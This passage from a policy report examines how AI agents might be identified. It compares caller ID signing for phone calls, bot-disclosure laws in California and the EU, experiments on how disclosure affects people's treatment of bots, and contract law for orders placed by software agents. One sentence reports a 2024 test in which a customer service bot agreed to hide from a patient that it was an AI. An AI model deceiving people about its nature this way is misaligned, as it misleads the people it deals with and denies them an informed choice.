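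Much of this conflict would disappear if a law distinguished reading a public page from acting in an account. A customer who orders ink has already given the store a name, an address and a card number, so labelling the agent takes away little anonymity. The store has money at stake and can use the label to ask for confirmation of an unusual order. Someone reading a public page has given the site none of these details, and the site can protect its servers by limiting how many pages any unlabelled visitor loads. Discrimination tests would still need an exemption, because researchers often have to open accounts and send requests to learn how a site or its users treat people.

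## Caller ID authentication and spoofed phone calls

Signed web requests are still too rare to show how well signatures keep impostors out. The American phone network provides better evidence, because most phone companies have had to sign calls since June 2021. Congress wanted to stop spoofing, in which a caller makes someone else's number appear on the recipient's screen. People who call over the internet can often display any number they want. This is sometimes legitimate, as when a salesperson's calls show the company's main number. Federal law bans spoofing only when the caller means to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

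### How a carrier signs a call

The system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after the two sets of technical standards behind it. The carrier that puts a call onto the network signs a short statement containing the caller's number, the number called, the time, and a grade of A, B or C for how much the carrier claims to know about the caller. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the phone network, explains the grades in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules:

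- A: the carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number.
- B: the carrier knows its customer but has not verified the right to the number.
- C: the carrier can vouch for neither, often because it only passed the call on from abroad.

Suppose the manufacturer in the earlier example now holds any change of bank details until the supplier confirms it by phone. An honest call would work like this:

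1. The supplier's accountant calls J. Palmer. The supplier's carrier assigned it the number, so the carrier grades the call A and signs the statement.
2. Other carriers pass the call along with the statement.
3. Palmer's carrier fetches the signing carrier's public key and checks that nobody has altered the statement.
4. Palmer's phone rings and shows the supplier's number. Her carrier can also feed the grade into the software it uses to block calls or mark them as spam.

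The fraudster who sent the false email then signs up with a small internet phone company, enters the supplier's number as the caller ID, and calls Palmer to "confirm" the new account. The caller ID information her carrier receives depends on the call's route.

| Route of the spoofed call | What Palmer's carrier receives |
|---|---|
| The fraudster's carrier checks who holds the number | A valid signature with a B, if the carrier accepts the call at all |
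| The fraudster's carrier takes the fraudster's word | A valid signature with an A |
| The call enters from abroad through an American carrier | A valid signature with a C |
| The call crosses an older link that cannot carry signatures | No signature |

If the fraudster's carrier is careless, the call looks just as trustworthy as the real supplier's. The carrier has signed a false statement, which differs from the ID spoofing and instance spoofing that Chan and colleagues described because nobody has forged or copied a signature. Palmer would be safer if she hung up and rang the supplier on a number already in her files.

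A low grade doesn't prove fraud either. When a business gets its number from one company and places calls through another, its calls will normally get a B. Convo, which relays calls for deaf people, told the FCC it feared that its users' calls would get a C and that carriers would block them.

### The mandate and its cost

The TRACED Act of 2019 directed the FCC to make carriers adopt the system by 30 June 2021 on the parts of their networks that use internet technology. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) records the exceptions. Carriers with 100,000 lines or fewer initially had until June 2023, but the FCC moved the deadline up to June 2022 for those without their own network equipment because it found that they were likely sources of illegal robocalls. By December 2025, only two hardship extensions remained,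 for small satellite carriers and for carriers that could not get the token needed for signing certificates. The older, non-internet parts of networks are still exempt.

Some carriers used to let another company sign their calls with that company's certificate, so the signature identified the wrong business. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) ended this practice in September 2025. More than 550 carriers joined the system that year, bringing the total to over 1,900, according to STI-GA (2026), the industry body that sets the conditions for signing.

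The FCC gave small carriers extra time because the cost was high relative to their revenue and few vendors served them. The yearly fee is now modest, ranging from $450 for the smallest carriers to $97,500 for the largest. Carriers also pay for software and certificates, and those with old equipment may have to replace it before they can sign calls.

### What the call data show

TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, publishes monthly figures from carriers that use its products. The share of calls that arrived with a signature fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. It then rose to 54.8% in August 2026, the highest level the company has seen, according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TNS (2026), which analyses call traffic, puts the share at about 85% between the seven largest carriers and around 20% for the rest.

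The next table applies TransNexus's August rates to 100,000 calls. The figures for each grade add up to 47.5% of calls, somewhat less than the total TransNexus reports for signed calls.

| Grade | Calls | Share that are robocalls | Robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33,800 | 1.6% | 541 |
| B | 5,700 | 3.8% | 217 |
| C | 8,000 | 7.8% | 624 |

The grades are informative, since a call with a C is about five times as likely to be a robocall as a call with an A. But A calls are so common that they still account for 39% of the robocalls in the table. (Some robocalls, such as appointment reminders, are perfectly legal.)

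An illegal call can also correctly receive an A. The grade covers only the caller's right to use the number, and a scammer who rents a number has that right. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carry an A, but some of those grades may be correct.

The FCC cites two other figures that are better evidence of bad grading. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. TNS looked at calls from invalid numbers, which nobody has a right to use. In the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of these calls, compared with 57% for smaller carriers.

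Complaints about spoofing fell from 53,763 in 2020 to 29,180 in 2024, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller* (2025). Caller ID authentication may have contributed, but carriers also began blocking more calls in those years, and some people may have stopped complaining. Complaints about sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list rose 26% in 2024, to 73,028. Some callers may have switched from spoofed numbers to rented ones, but the complaint figures are not enough to confirm this.

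### Carriers that vouch for strangers

Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary in 2024, voters received robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The calls displayed the number of a local political figure who was not involved. Lingo Telecom had given 3,978 of these calls an A grade because its customer had promised, in general terms, to use only numbers it had a right to. Voters could not have learned from the grade, even if it had been correct, that software had produced the voice.

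The FCC fined Steve Kramer, who was behind the calls, $6 million. In December 2024 it referred the case to the Justice Department, as it does when people fail to pay. The FCC also proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo, which later settled.

Carriers have a financial reason to be careless, because they earn money from the calls they carry. Many also sell service through resellers, and sometimes several resellers stand between the carrier and the caller. The carrier then knows its reseller but not the caller.

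STI-GA can stop a carrier from signing calls by revoking its token. In 2025 it revoked 99 tokens for unpaid fees and 99 for missing revenue data, but it told FCC staff that it had never permanently revoked a token for bad call grading on its own initiative. It says some carriers corrected the problem after complaints. The FCC thinks STI-GA may be too forgiving and relies too heavily on formal complaints. The carriers that STI-GA supervises also fund it and sit on its board, which is unlikely to encourage strictness.

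Stricter supervision could achieve a lot because the abuse is concentrated. ZipDX, a phone company that campaigns against robocalls, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. The FCC now proposes to stop carriers from giving calls an A rating based only on a customer's general promise. A customer that got its number from another company could instead present a certificate from that company.

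### Calls that lose their signature

Signatures travel only over internet connections. If a call crosses one older link, the signature is lost, even if every carrier before and after it uses modern equipment. According to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, eight organisations raised this problem in comments to the FCC on how well the system works, and five raised the problem of undeserved A-level attestations.

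The cause is often innocent, since carriers tend to choose the cheapest route. But TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) raises the suspicion that some carriers choose older links to hide their identity from the carriers that receive their calls, while still complying with the signing rule. Choosing routes by price could produce the same pattern.

Nearly half of all calls arrive unsigned, so a carrier cannot treat a missing signature as a warning. The FCC has proposed banning carriers from choosing a link that drops signatures when one that keeps them is available. The proposal would also require most carriers to block unsigned calls that reach them over the internet, except emergency calls. The FCC acknowledges that the worst carriers might respond by abandoning internet connections.

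### The Robocall Mitigation Database

The FCC also keeps a public register of carriers, the Robocall Mitigation Database. Each carrier must state whether it signs calls and describe how it prevents illegal ones. Other carriers must refuse calls that come directly from an unlisted carrier, so removal can put a company out of business. The register had over 11,000 entries in July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

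Many entries have been careless. In December 2024, the FCC ordered 2,411 carriers to correct their filings or explain why they should stay on the register. The following August it removed 185, all of which had also apparently taken part in illegal robocall campaigns or failed to help investigators (FCC, 2025). It removed another 1,203 later that month. Mondaq's *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Removes an Additional 1,203 Non-Compliant Voice Service Providers* reports that some of them seem to have been on the list by mistake. The FCC most recently removed 14 carriers on 2 September 2026, which Sandberg (2026) describes in *FCC Crackdown on Illegal Robocallers!* as part of a continuing campaign.

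A dishonest carrier can place a huge number of calls in a few days, so eight months is a long time to leave it connected. Some removed carriers also quickly filed again, and others had a second entry under the name of an owner or affiliate. STI-GA checked the carriers named in the December 2024 order against its own list and found 52 possible matches, but by the end of 2025 it had revoked only seven tokens as a result of removals. It says it moved slowly to avoid cutting off legitimate companies, which seems reasonable given the apparent mistakes. But whoever runs a register that accepts filings first and checks them years later will always have to choose between speed and accuracy.

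### Tracing a call to its source

Signing has been most clearly useful to investigators. Bercu (2025), who heads the Industry Traceback Group, told Congress that without a signature, each carrier knows only which company handed it the call. The group therefore traces calls backwards from the recipient's carrier, sometimes through six or more companies. Government investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each company. Since January 2024, carriers have had to respond within 24 hours, but a trace through six carriers could still take six days. If the signature reaches the recipient's carrier, that carrier can immediately read the originating carrier's name, though only the originating carrier can identify the caller.

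ZipDX reports that the originating carrier had signed the call in about 65% of traces. The group started 3,606 traces of suspected illegal robocalls in 2024. Of the traces it completed, 69% ended with the originating carrier warning the caller or cutting them off, down from 84% in 2023. The 24-hour rule probably contributes as much to these results as the signatures do, because it also works on unsigned calls.

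### What carries over to AI agents

Suppose AI companies signed their agents' requests and graded how well they knew each user. An A might mean the company had checked the user's identity and authority to spend an employer's money, while a C might mean it had only an email address. A bank could insist on an A for large payments. But AI companies would be under pressure to give every user an A, because users would leave if banks kept refusing their agents. The grades would be reliable only if somebody tested them and penalised companies that got them wrong.

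Some tests could take little work. Calls from invalid numbers reveal careless carriers without any investigation of the caller, and a supervisor could similarly search agent labels for principals that do not exist, such as dissolved companies. Exempting small AI companies for long would be unwise, because fraudsters would be likely to switch to them.

In other ways, agents would be much harder to supervise. A call must enter the phone network through a carrier, and carriers must register. The FCC argues that checking carriers is more feasible than checking customers, because it had 10,872 carrier filings in April 2026, while the country had 471 million retail phone connections. Anyone can run an agent on a laptop, so there could eventually be about as many agent operators as phone customers. The companies that issue phone numbers also keep records of who received them, whereas nobody outside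 the manufacturer has a record of who may change a supplier's bank details.

The biggest difference from labeling AI agents is that the duty to sign covers calls by people as well as machines. If nearly every call carried a signature, carriers could safely block the rest. A website could not safely block every unsigned visitor, because that would shut out its human customers.

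## Laws and experiments on telling people they are dealing with a bot

Caller ID authentication identifies a phone number but doesn't show whether the speaker is human, so someone who answers a properly signed call may be talking to software without knowing it. California has restricted bots that pose as people online since 2019, and since August 2026 the European Union has required companies to design AI systems to disclose that they are AI. But experiments have found that people often treat a partner worse once they believe it is a machine. Honest labels may therefore have a drawback, and companies have a reason not to disclose their agents.

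### California's bot law and its successors

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) took effect on 1 July 2019. It bans people from using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if they also mean to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

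These conditions exclude many cases. If a shop's agent calls itself Emma but describes a printer accurately, the shop has probably not broken this law, because the customer is misled only about Emma. The definition of a bot is also narrow, covering an online account only if people carry out almost none of its actions. J. Palmer's account, which she shares with the payment agent AP-07, would probably not qualify, even though nobody dealing with it could tell whether she or the agent was typing.

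The act names no enforcer and sets no penalty, though prosecutors could perhaps use California's general ban on unlawful business practices. A 2025 bill, AB 410, as amended, would have let state and local prosecutors enforce its rules, with civil penalties for violators. It would have required any bot that a reasonable person might take for a human to identify itself at first contact and answer truthfully when asked. Legislators in 2018 worried mainly about commerce and politics, but bots could now pass as people in many other settings, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *AB 410* (2025). The bill passed the Assembly, but a Senate committee held it on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

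California has instead passed laws for particular kinds of chatbot. One took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, which simulate human relationships. It requires a disclosure if a reasonable user would be misled. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) notes that injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend on prosecutors.

The other, AB 1609, became law on 28 September 2026 and covers customer service at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These businesses must disclose when a customer is dealing with a chatbot and let the customer ask for a person. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California legislation end of session check in* adds that the business must try in good faith to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or arrange an appointment within one business day. This makes the notice more useful, because a customer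 who dislikes the bot can ask for a person instead of leaving.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Its categories include parental consent and content prohibited for minors, which suggests that legislators are mostly thinking of chatbots that people talk to, rather than agents that do tasks such as paying invoices.

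### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI. Providers are the companies that develop an AI system, or have it developed, and offer it under their own name. The article makes exceptions where the use of AI is obvious and for some systems used to investigate crime.

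The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the rule to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things. These agents must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. If a provider cannot predict whether its agent will interact with people, it must design the agent to identify itself whenever an interaction is reasonably likely. The table applies the guidelines to AP-07.

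| Step | Notice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AP-07 changes a supplier's bank details in the accounts system | None | Only software receives the request |
| AP-07 asks L. Brandt, the finance manager, to approve a payment | At the point of approval | Brandt must know what she is relying on, unless it is already obvious to her |
| AP-07 emails the supplier's accountant to confirm the account number | "AI agent acting for the manufacturer", at the top of the email | The accountant is dealing directly with the agent |
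| Palmer corrects AP-07's draft email and sends it herself | None | The accountant is dealing with Palmer |

The rule requires no notice for the step that lost the money. A fraudster's agent would have to identify itself when it emailed the manufacturer, but a fraudster will presumably ignore that requirement.

The duty to name the principal would help an investigator most, but it is also the most open to legal challenge. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide that they go beyond the text.

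The last row of the table differs from the EU's approach to trading, where ESMA classes an order as algorithmic even if a person has to approve it. However, the Commission insists on a proper review and warns companies not to avoid the notice by arguing that a person could have stepped in. If Palmer sent forty of AP-07's emails in an afternoon without reading them, each email should probably still carry the notice.

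The Commission applies the exception for obvious cases only when an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot open to the public does not. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough disclosure, and neither is a mark that only software can read. An agent that signs its web requests would therefore still need to tell a shop assistant that it is AI.

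The duty falls on the provider, so the manufacturer has to build the notice only if it developed AP-07 itself. A company that sells agents has good reason to make the notice hard for customers to switch off. Free and open-source systems are not exempt, so a volunteer who publishes a complete shopping agent would also have to include a notice.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Anyone affected can complain to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

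### How people respond to a disclosed bot

The best-known figure comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human staff. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes the calls as offers to renew loans. Customers who unknowingly talked to a bot were as likely to buy as those who spoke to proficient staff, and four times as likely as those who spoke to inexperienced staff.

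When a bot selling loans said it was a bot before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. For every 100 loans the bot sold without saying so, inexperienced staff would have sold about 25, and the bot would have sold about 20 if it had said so first. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

Also in 2019, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, separated the effect of the label from the effect of the bot's behaviour. Their 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. Half played a bot and half a person, and about half of each group was told the opposite.

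People who played bots cooperated slightly more (46%) than people who played humans (41%), because the bot was good at rewarding cooperation. But when people knew they were playing a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bot's advantage. The gap did not close as the game went on. Telling another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human made almost no difference.

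Both experiments were done before ChatGPT, when few people had dealt with a capable AI, so the results could well be out of date in all but one respect. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied 2,234 people in the United States who bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was a person.

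In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than the other players (£0.73 a round compared with £0.88). They were slightly less likely to be part of a deal, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds.

The researchers told some groups that the AI was acting for a human, which is how most business agents work. The gap was £0.148 a round in those groups and £0.160 where the AI supposedly acted for itself. Participants seem to have given little weight to the person who would bear the loss, although the experiment could not quite rule out a modest effect.

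Conversation may do more to help people cooperate with bots. In another repeated prisoner's dilemma, *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) found that people who could exchange messages with an AI partner cooperated with it no less than with a human, even when they exchanged messages only once. The most common strategy against the AI was to cooperate every time, while against a human it was to copy the partner's previous move. Agents that email suppliers or chat with customers are more like these partners than like the silent bots of 2019.

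It is harder to tell when evidence from real businesses was collected. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot reduced response rates by about 11%, and giving the bot filler words and interjections made up for some of the loss. Although the article is dated 2026, its reference number suggests that the journal received it in 2022, so these drivers may not have been much more used to AI than the customers in the sales experiment.

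The 80%, 18% and 11% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the penalty has shrunk. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) finds that people often cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial, but that AI has no consistent effect on cooperation overall. It seems that the penalty still exists in some settings and that its size depends heavily on the task.

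### Why a voluntary rule rewards concealment

Suppose two lenders use the same sales bot, and each would sell 100 loans a week if it hid the bot. If the 2019 result still held, a lender that disclosed its bot would sell about 20. If disclosure were voluntary, that lender would lose most of its business to the other, so neither would have much reason to disclose. Some companies have already built products that can exploit the advantage of hiding a bot. In a 2024 test that the California committee describes, a customer service bot from Bland AI agreed to hide from a patient that it was a bot, and said she "won't even know she's talking to an AI agent".

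A mandatory rule would put the two lenders on equal terms, but each would sell 20 loans. They might go back to human staff, which would cost more, or stop calling. If the bot's offers were good, customers would lose too. In the freight experiment, a driver who ignored a disclosed bot may have missed a load he would have wanted.

A label that reduces sales does not always harm customers, though. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues tested labels on car-review summaries in an experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales platform. When a summary listed both strengths and weaknesses, adding the words "AI-generated" raised dealer appointments from 1,752 to 2,164 but reduced purchases from 70 to 38. The groups compared were of similar size.

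The researchers think the label made the summary more credible, including its list of the car's faults. If so, some buyers may have avoided an expensive mistake. There were few purchases, and the label was on a text rather than a conversational bot, but the result suggests that sales may be a poor measure of whether disclosure does harm.

The disadvantage of disclosure is more troubling when the agent works for a customer. A tenant whose agent has to identify itself as a bot to a landlord might get worse terms than a neighbour who negotiates in person. People who find negotiating difficult, perhaps because of a disability or a language barrier, could not easily avoid this by negotiating for themselves.

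Companies can try to soften the effect of the notice. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing the bot later in the process reduced the penalty, but Article 50(1) requires the notice no later than the first interaction. A policy brief, *When sales agents aren't human* (2025), recommends disclosing before the conversation and giving the bot humour, emojis and a personal touch. That complies with the timing rule, but a very human manner could make people forget the notice. The Commission requires another disclosure when someone seems likely to be confused about what they are talking to.

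Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues considered whether people might agree to let bots hide that they are bots, much as orchestras agree to audition musicians behind a screen. A bot can't ask for permission to pass as human without giving itself away, so society would have to approve the practice in advance, for particular uses. Freight offers might be a reasonable use to approve, since a driver can check the load and the price, but loans would be a poor one, because the borrower relies on what the caller tells them.

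### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In a letter about AB 410, EFF argued that a disclosure rule covering all bots, not just malicious or deceptive ones, would serve no significant interest and violate the amendment. EFF reasoned that some chatbots only deliver answers a person wrote in advance, so forcing the bot to add a sentence forces its author to add one. It added that people also write the code of more sophisticated chatbots.

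The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the argument works better for older bots, which give answers a programmer prepared in advance, than for generative AI, whose sentences nobody chooses beforehand. The committee cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in a 2024 Supreme Court case that the connection between a person's free-speech rights and a system's output may weaken as the system makes more of the choices itself.

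The committee also argued that courts routinely uphold disclosure rules because they are usually less burdensome than bans. AB 410 would have let a bot discuss anything as long as it disclosed that it was a bot. But the committee conceded that someone might shape a model's output so carefully that it expressed their own views, and that courts would have to decide case by case when that had happened.

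Both arguments have some force, and which is stronger probably depends on what the bot is doing. An agent ordering printer ink or selling a loan expresses very little, and the other party has money at stake. A bot that publishes someone's anonymous political satire expresses much more, as a pamphlet does. A law limited to actions such as payments, contracts and applications to public bodies would avoid most of the hard cases. Requiring a company to record an agent's name in its own log should be even easier to defend, because it doesn't change what the agent says to anyone.

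### Customers, approvers and auditors

A customer who is told they are dealing with a bot can hang up or offer less. An auditor reads the log after the deal is done, so a label there can't change the outcome. In the bargaining experiment, a label that appeared only in the researchers' files could not have changed how the players split the points. The penalty for disclosure is therefore a poor argument against naming agents in audit trails. The AI Act's duties to keep logs raise different problems.

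An internal label could still change behaviour before an auditor sees it. If managers think less of work marked "AI", employees have a reason to run agents under their own logins, and the record becomes misleading again. None of these experiments tested whether this happens. Auditors may also be prejudiced, and one who sees AP-07's name beside a bad payment might blame the agent and overlook the manager who gave it too much authority. A log that names both makes this mistake less likely.

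Like customers, some people who read labels inside a company can act at once. Palmer might check a change more carefully if the screen shows that AP-07 proposed it, or she might trust the agent and check less. A bank can hold a payment if it learns that an agent sent it. If banks held every such payment, firms would soon go back to sending them under a clerk's login. Banks could reduce that temptation by instead holding payments to new account numbers, whether a person or an agent entered the number.

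Legislators could also require the label only in the log, and let the agent tell customers it is a bot only if they ask. The lender in the earlier example would keep its sales, and an investigator could still trace a bad loan to the bot. But customers who suspected nothing would never ask, so they would lose the chance to decide how far to trust the caller. Giving them that chance is the main purpose of Article 50(1). This compromise might suit low-stakes calls, such as confirming a delivery time.

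### Notices that people stop noticing

The Commission worries that people will get so used to AI notices that they stop seeing them, which it calls "banner blindness". It thinks one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, but it expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, and where people need to keep control over an agent's actions.

A notice can also fail when people see it. Just before Article 50 took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). A prominent AI label made practically no difference. The chatbot moved people's opinions by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale with the label and by 12.6 points without a notice.

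Almost 98% of participants who saw the label remembered it afterwards, but it gave them no new information, since 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one.

This may not justify a broader exception for obvious cases, because the participants were typing to a polished chatbot in an online study. The label probably matters most where the bot is hardest to recognise. Someone who answers a phone call from a convincing voice has far fewer clues, and the customers in the 2019 sales experiment clearly did not behave as though they already knew they were talking to a bot.

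Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested a fuller notice, which quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. This notice roughly halved the change in opinion, to 6.3 points. The Commission's requirement that agents name their principal gives customers some of the same information, because a customer who knows that an agent works for the seller can guess its aim. But a company could write a misleading notice, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such statements to be binding and open to audit.

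Vaguer warnings may not be enough. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment in which some participants were warned that the chatbot would promote certain products, and those products were marked "Sponsored". The study concluded that these notices did not make the chatbot's persuasion clear to shoppers.

The experiments were brief, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that even their fuller notice might lose its effect as people got used to it. Brandt, who approves AP-07's payments every day, would soon learn nothing from the words "prepared by AI", because they would appear on every payment. A rarer and more specific message, such as "AP-07 changed this supplier's account number today because of an email", would give her a reason to pick up the phone.

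## Electronic signature law and contracts made by software

Article 50(1) protects people by requiring that they be told when they are dealing with AI. For more than 25 years, American contract law has instead treated anyone who uses software to buy and sell as bound by the deals it makes, whether or not the other side knew that a program was involved. It doesn't require disclosure, so the software avoids the penalty that disclosed bots face. This approach suits businesses that already know each other, but does much less for someone harmed by a stranger's agent.

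### Software as a tool

The main state law is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, or UETA (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), a text that state legislatures can adopt. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) counted 49 states and Washington, D.C. that had adopted it. New York has its own similar law.

UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message "without review or action by an individual". This definition covers a shop's checkout page as well as an AI agent. The drafters' official comments describe such an agent as a tool and say that its user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw programs that learn from experience and change their own instructions, and suggested that courts could read the definition to include them.

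Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody at either company knows about it. The drafters reasoned that the intention a contract normally requires comes from programming and using the machine.

Section 9 determines whose act an electronic record was. An order belongs to a company if the company's staff or its electronic agent sent it, and the other side may prove this "in any manner". A digital signature is good evidence, but so are a password, a letterhead or a history of similar orders. A stronger security method only gives the evidence more weight. The drafters wanted courts to attribute a record to the person operating the machine rather than to the machine. For this purpose, the manufacturer's name matters much more than "AP-07".

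The U.S. *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000), or E-SIGN, covers interstate and foreign trade. Section 101(h) bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN has no test for attribution, so that question is left to other law, such as section 9 of UETA.

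The newest text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. The model law, published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", as AI agents generally do. Article 7 attributes an action to the person identified by a procedure the parties agreed on or, if they have none, to the person who used the system for that purpose. To find that person, a court might ask who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user cannot escape attribution just because the result was unexpected.

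UNCITRAL considered including in its model law a duty to disclose information about automated systems, but left it out because it did not want separate contract rules for deals made by people and deals made by software. Under Article 9 of the model law, any disclosure duty in a country's other laws still applies, so a country could adopt both the model law and a labelling requirement.

Companies have had little success blaming their software. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount, and in 2024 the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the bot, as a legal person distinct from the company, should answer for the mistake itself. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic Commerce*, the tribunal saw the bot as just one part of the airline's website.

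### An order for ten times too many

Suppose L. Brandt, the manufacturer's finance manager, tells a purchasing agent, BUY-03, to order 1,000 valves at $4 each. BUY-03 orders 10,000. The seller's software accepts the order, and no person at either company sees it until the valves arrive with a bill for $40,000.

There is a contract under section 14, and section 9 attributes the order to the manufacturer. Whether the manufacturer can cancel depends on where the extra zero came from.

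If BUY-03 sent the right number and something changed it on the way, section 10(1) might help the manufacturer. The manufacturer can cancel if the companies had agreed on a security procedure for catching such changes, the manufacturer followed it, and the seller missed the change because it did not follow the procedure.

Section 10(2) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act covers a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who mistakenly orders 10,000 valves on a seller's website. The shopper can cancel if the site gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, so a confirmation screen is enough to protect the seller. To cancel, the shopper must also promptly tell the seller, return the valves and not have benefited from them.

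The most likely error for an AI agent is a third kind, in which BUY-03 misreads a stock report and decides to order 10,000. Section 10(2) probably does not cover this, because it refers to an error "made by the individual", and the drafters' comments leave the agent's own errors to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that the section does let customers reverse an agent's mistakes, even if the agent's provider has disclaimed responsibility for them. That reading works better when a customer mistypes an instruction to an agent that another company runs.

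Under the general law of mistake, a company that made an error the other side did not share can usually cancel the contract only if the error was serious, the company did not bear the risk of it, and either the other side had reason to know about it or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The manufacturer's best argument is therefore that the seller should have noticed the error. The table shows how much a label on the order would help.

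| | No label | "Sent by AI agent BUY-03" | "Sent by AI agent BUY-03; limit 2,000 units" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose order is it? | The manufacturer's | The manufacturer's | The manufacturer's, though it can argue that BUY-03 had no authority to place it |
| How can the seller prove that? | Login, delivery address, past orders | The same, plus the agent's name | The same, plus the agent's name |
| Should the seller have suspected an error? | Only if the order was unusual for this customer | Probably no more than without the label | Yes, because the order was five times the limit |

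A label that identifies the sender only as an AI agent changes almost nothing, because a seller that knows agents make mistakes still can't telephone every customer who uses one. A label that also states the agent's limit would make a difference, and a delegation token could carry that limit. Sellers may not welcome such labels, because a seller that overlooks the limit could be left with 10,000 valves it had already shipped. Some might refuse orders from agents that state a limit, unless the law or a large customer insisted.

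UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule for this situation. Under Article 8, the seller could not rely on the order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it. The first condition may become harder to meet as agents' mistakes become better known. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about negligence, that after so many published incidents, companies should foresee the risk of an agent acting unpredictably. A court could still decide that the manufacturer had no reason to expect this particular order.

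The second condition is hard to apply when the seller's side is automated too, because nobody there knew anything about the order. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange had let B2C2's trading program sell at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. The judges asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program and found that he had not known of any mistake, so Quoine lost. That test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but the developer of an AI sales agent may never have thought about valves, so asking what the developer knew would help little. UNCITRAL discussed a rule on how to judge a company's knowledge and intentions when software acts for it, but left the matter to judges.

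### Utah's licensed signatures

UETA's drafters noted that it was not a digital signature statute. Utah had passed one four years earlier, and Government Technology's *Digital Signature Law Inked* described the state at the time as the first to pass such a law and a model for others.

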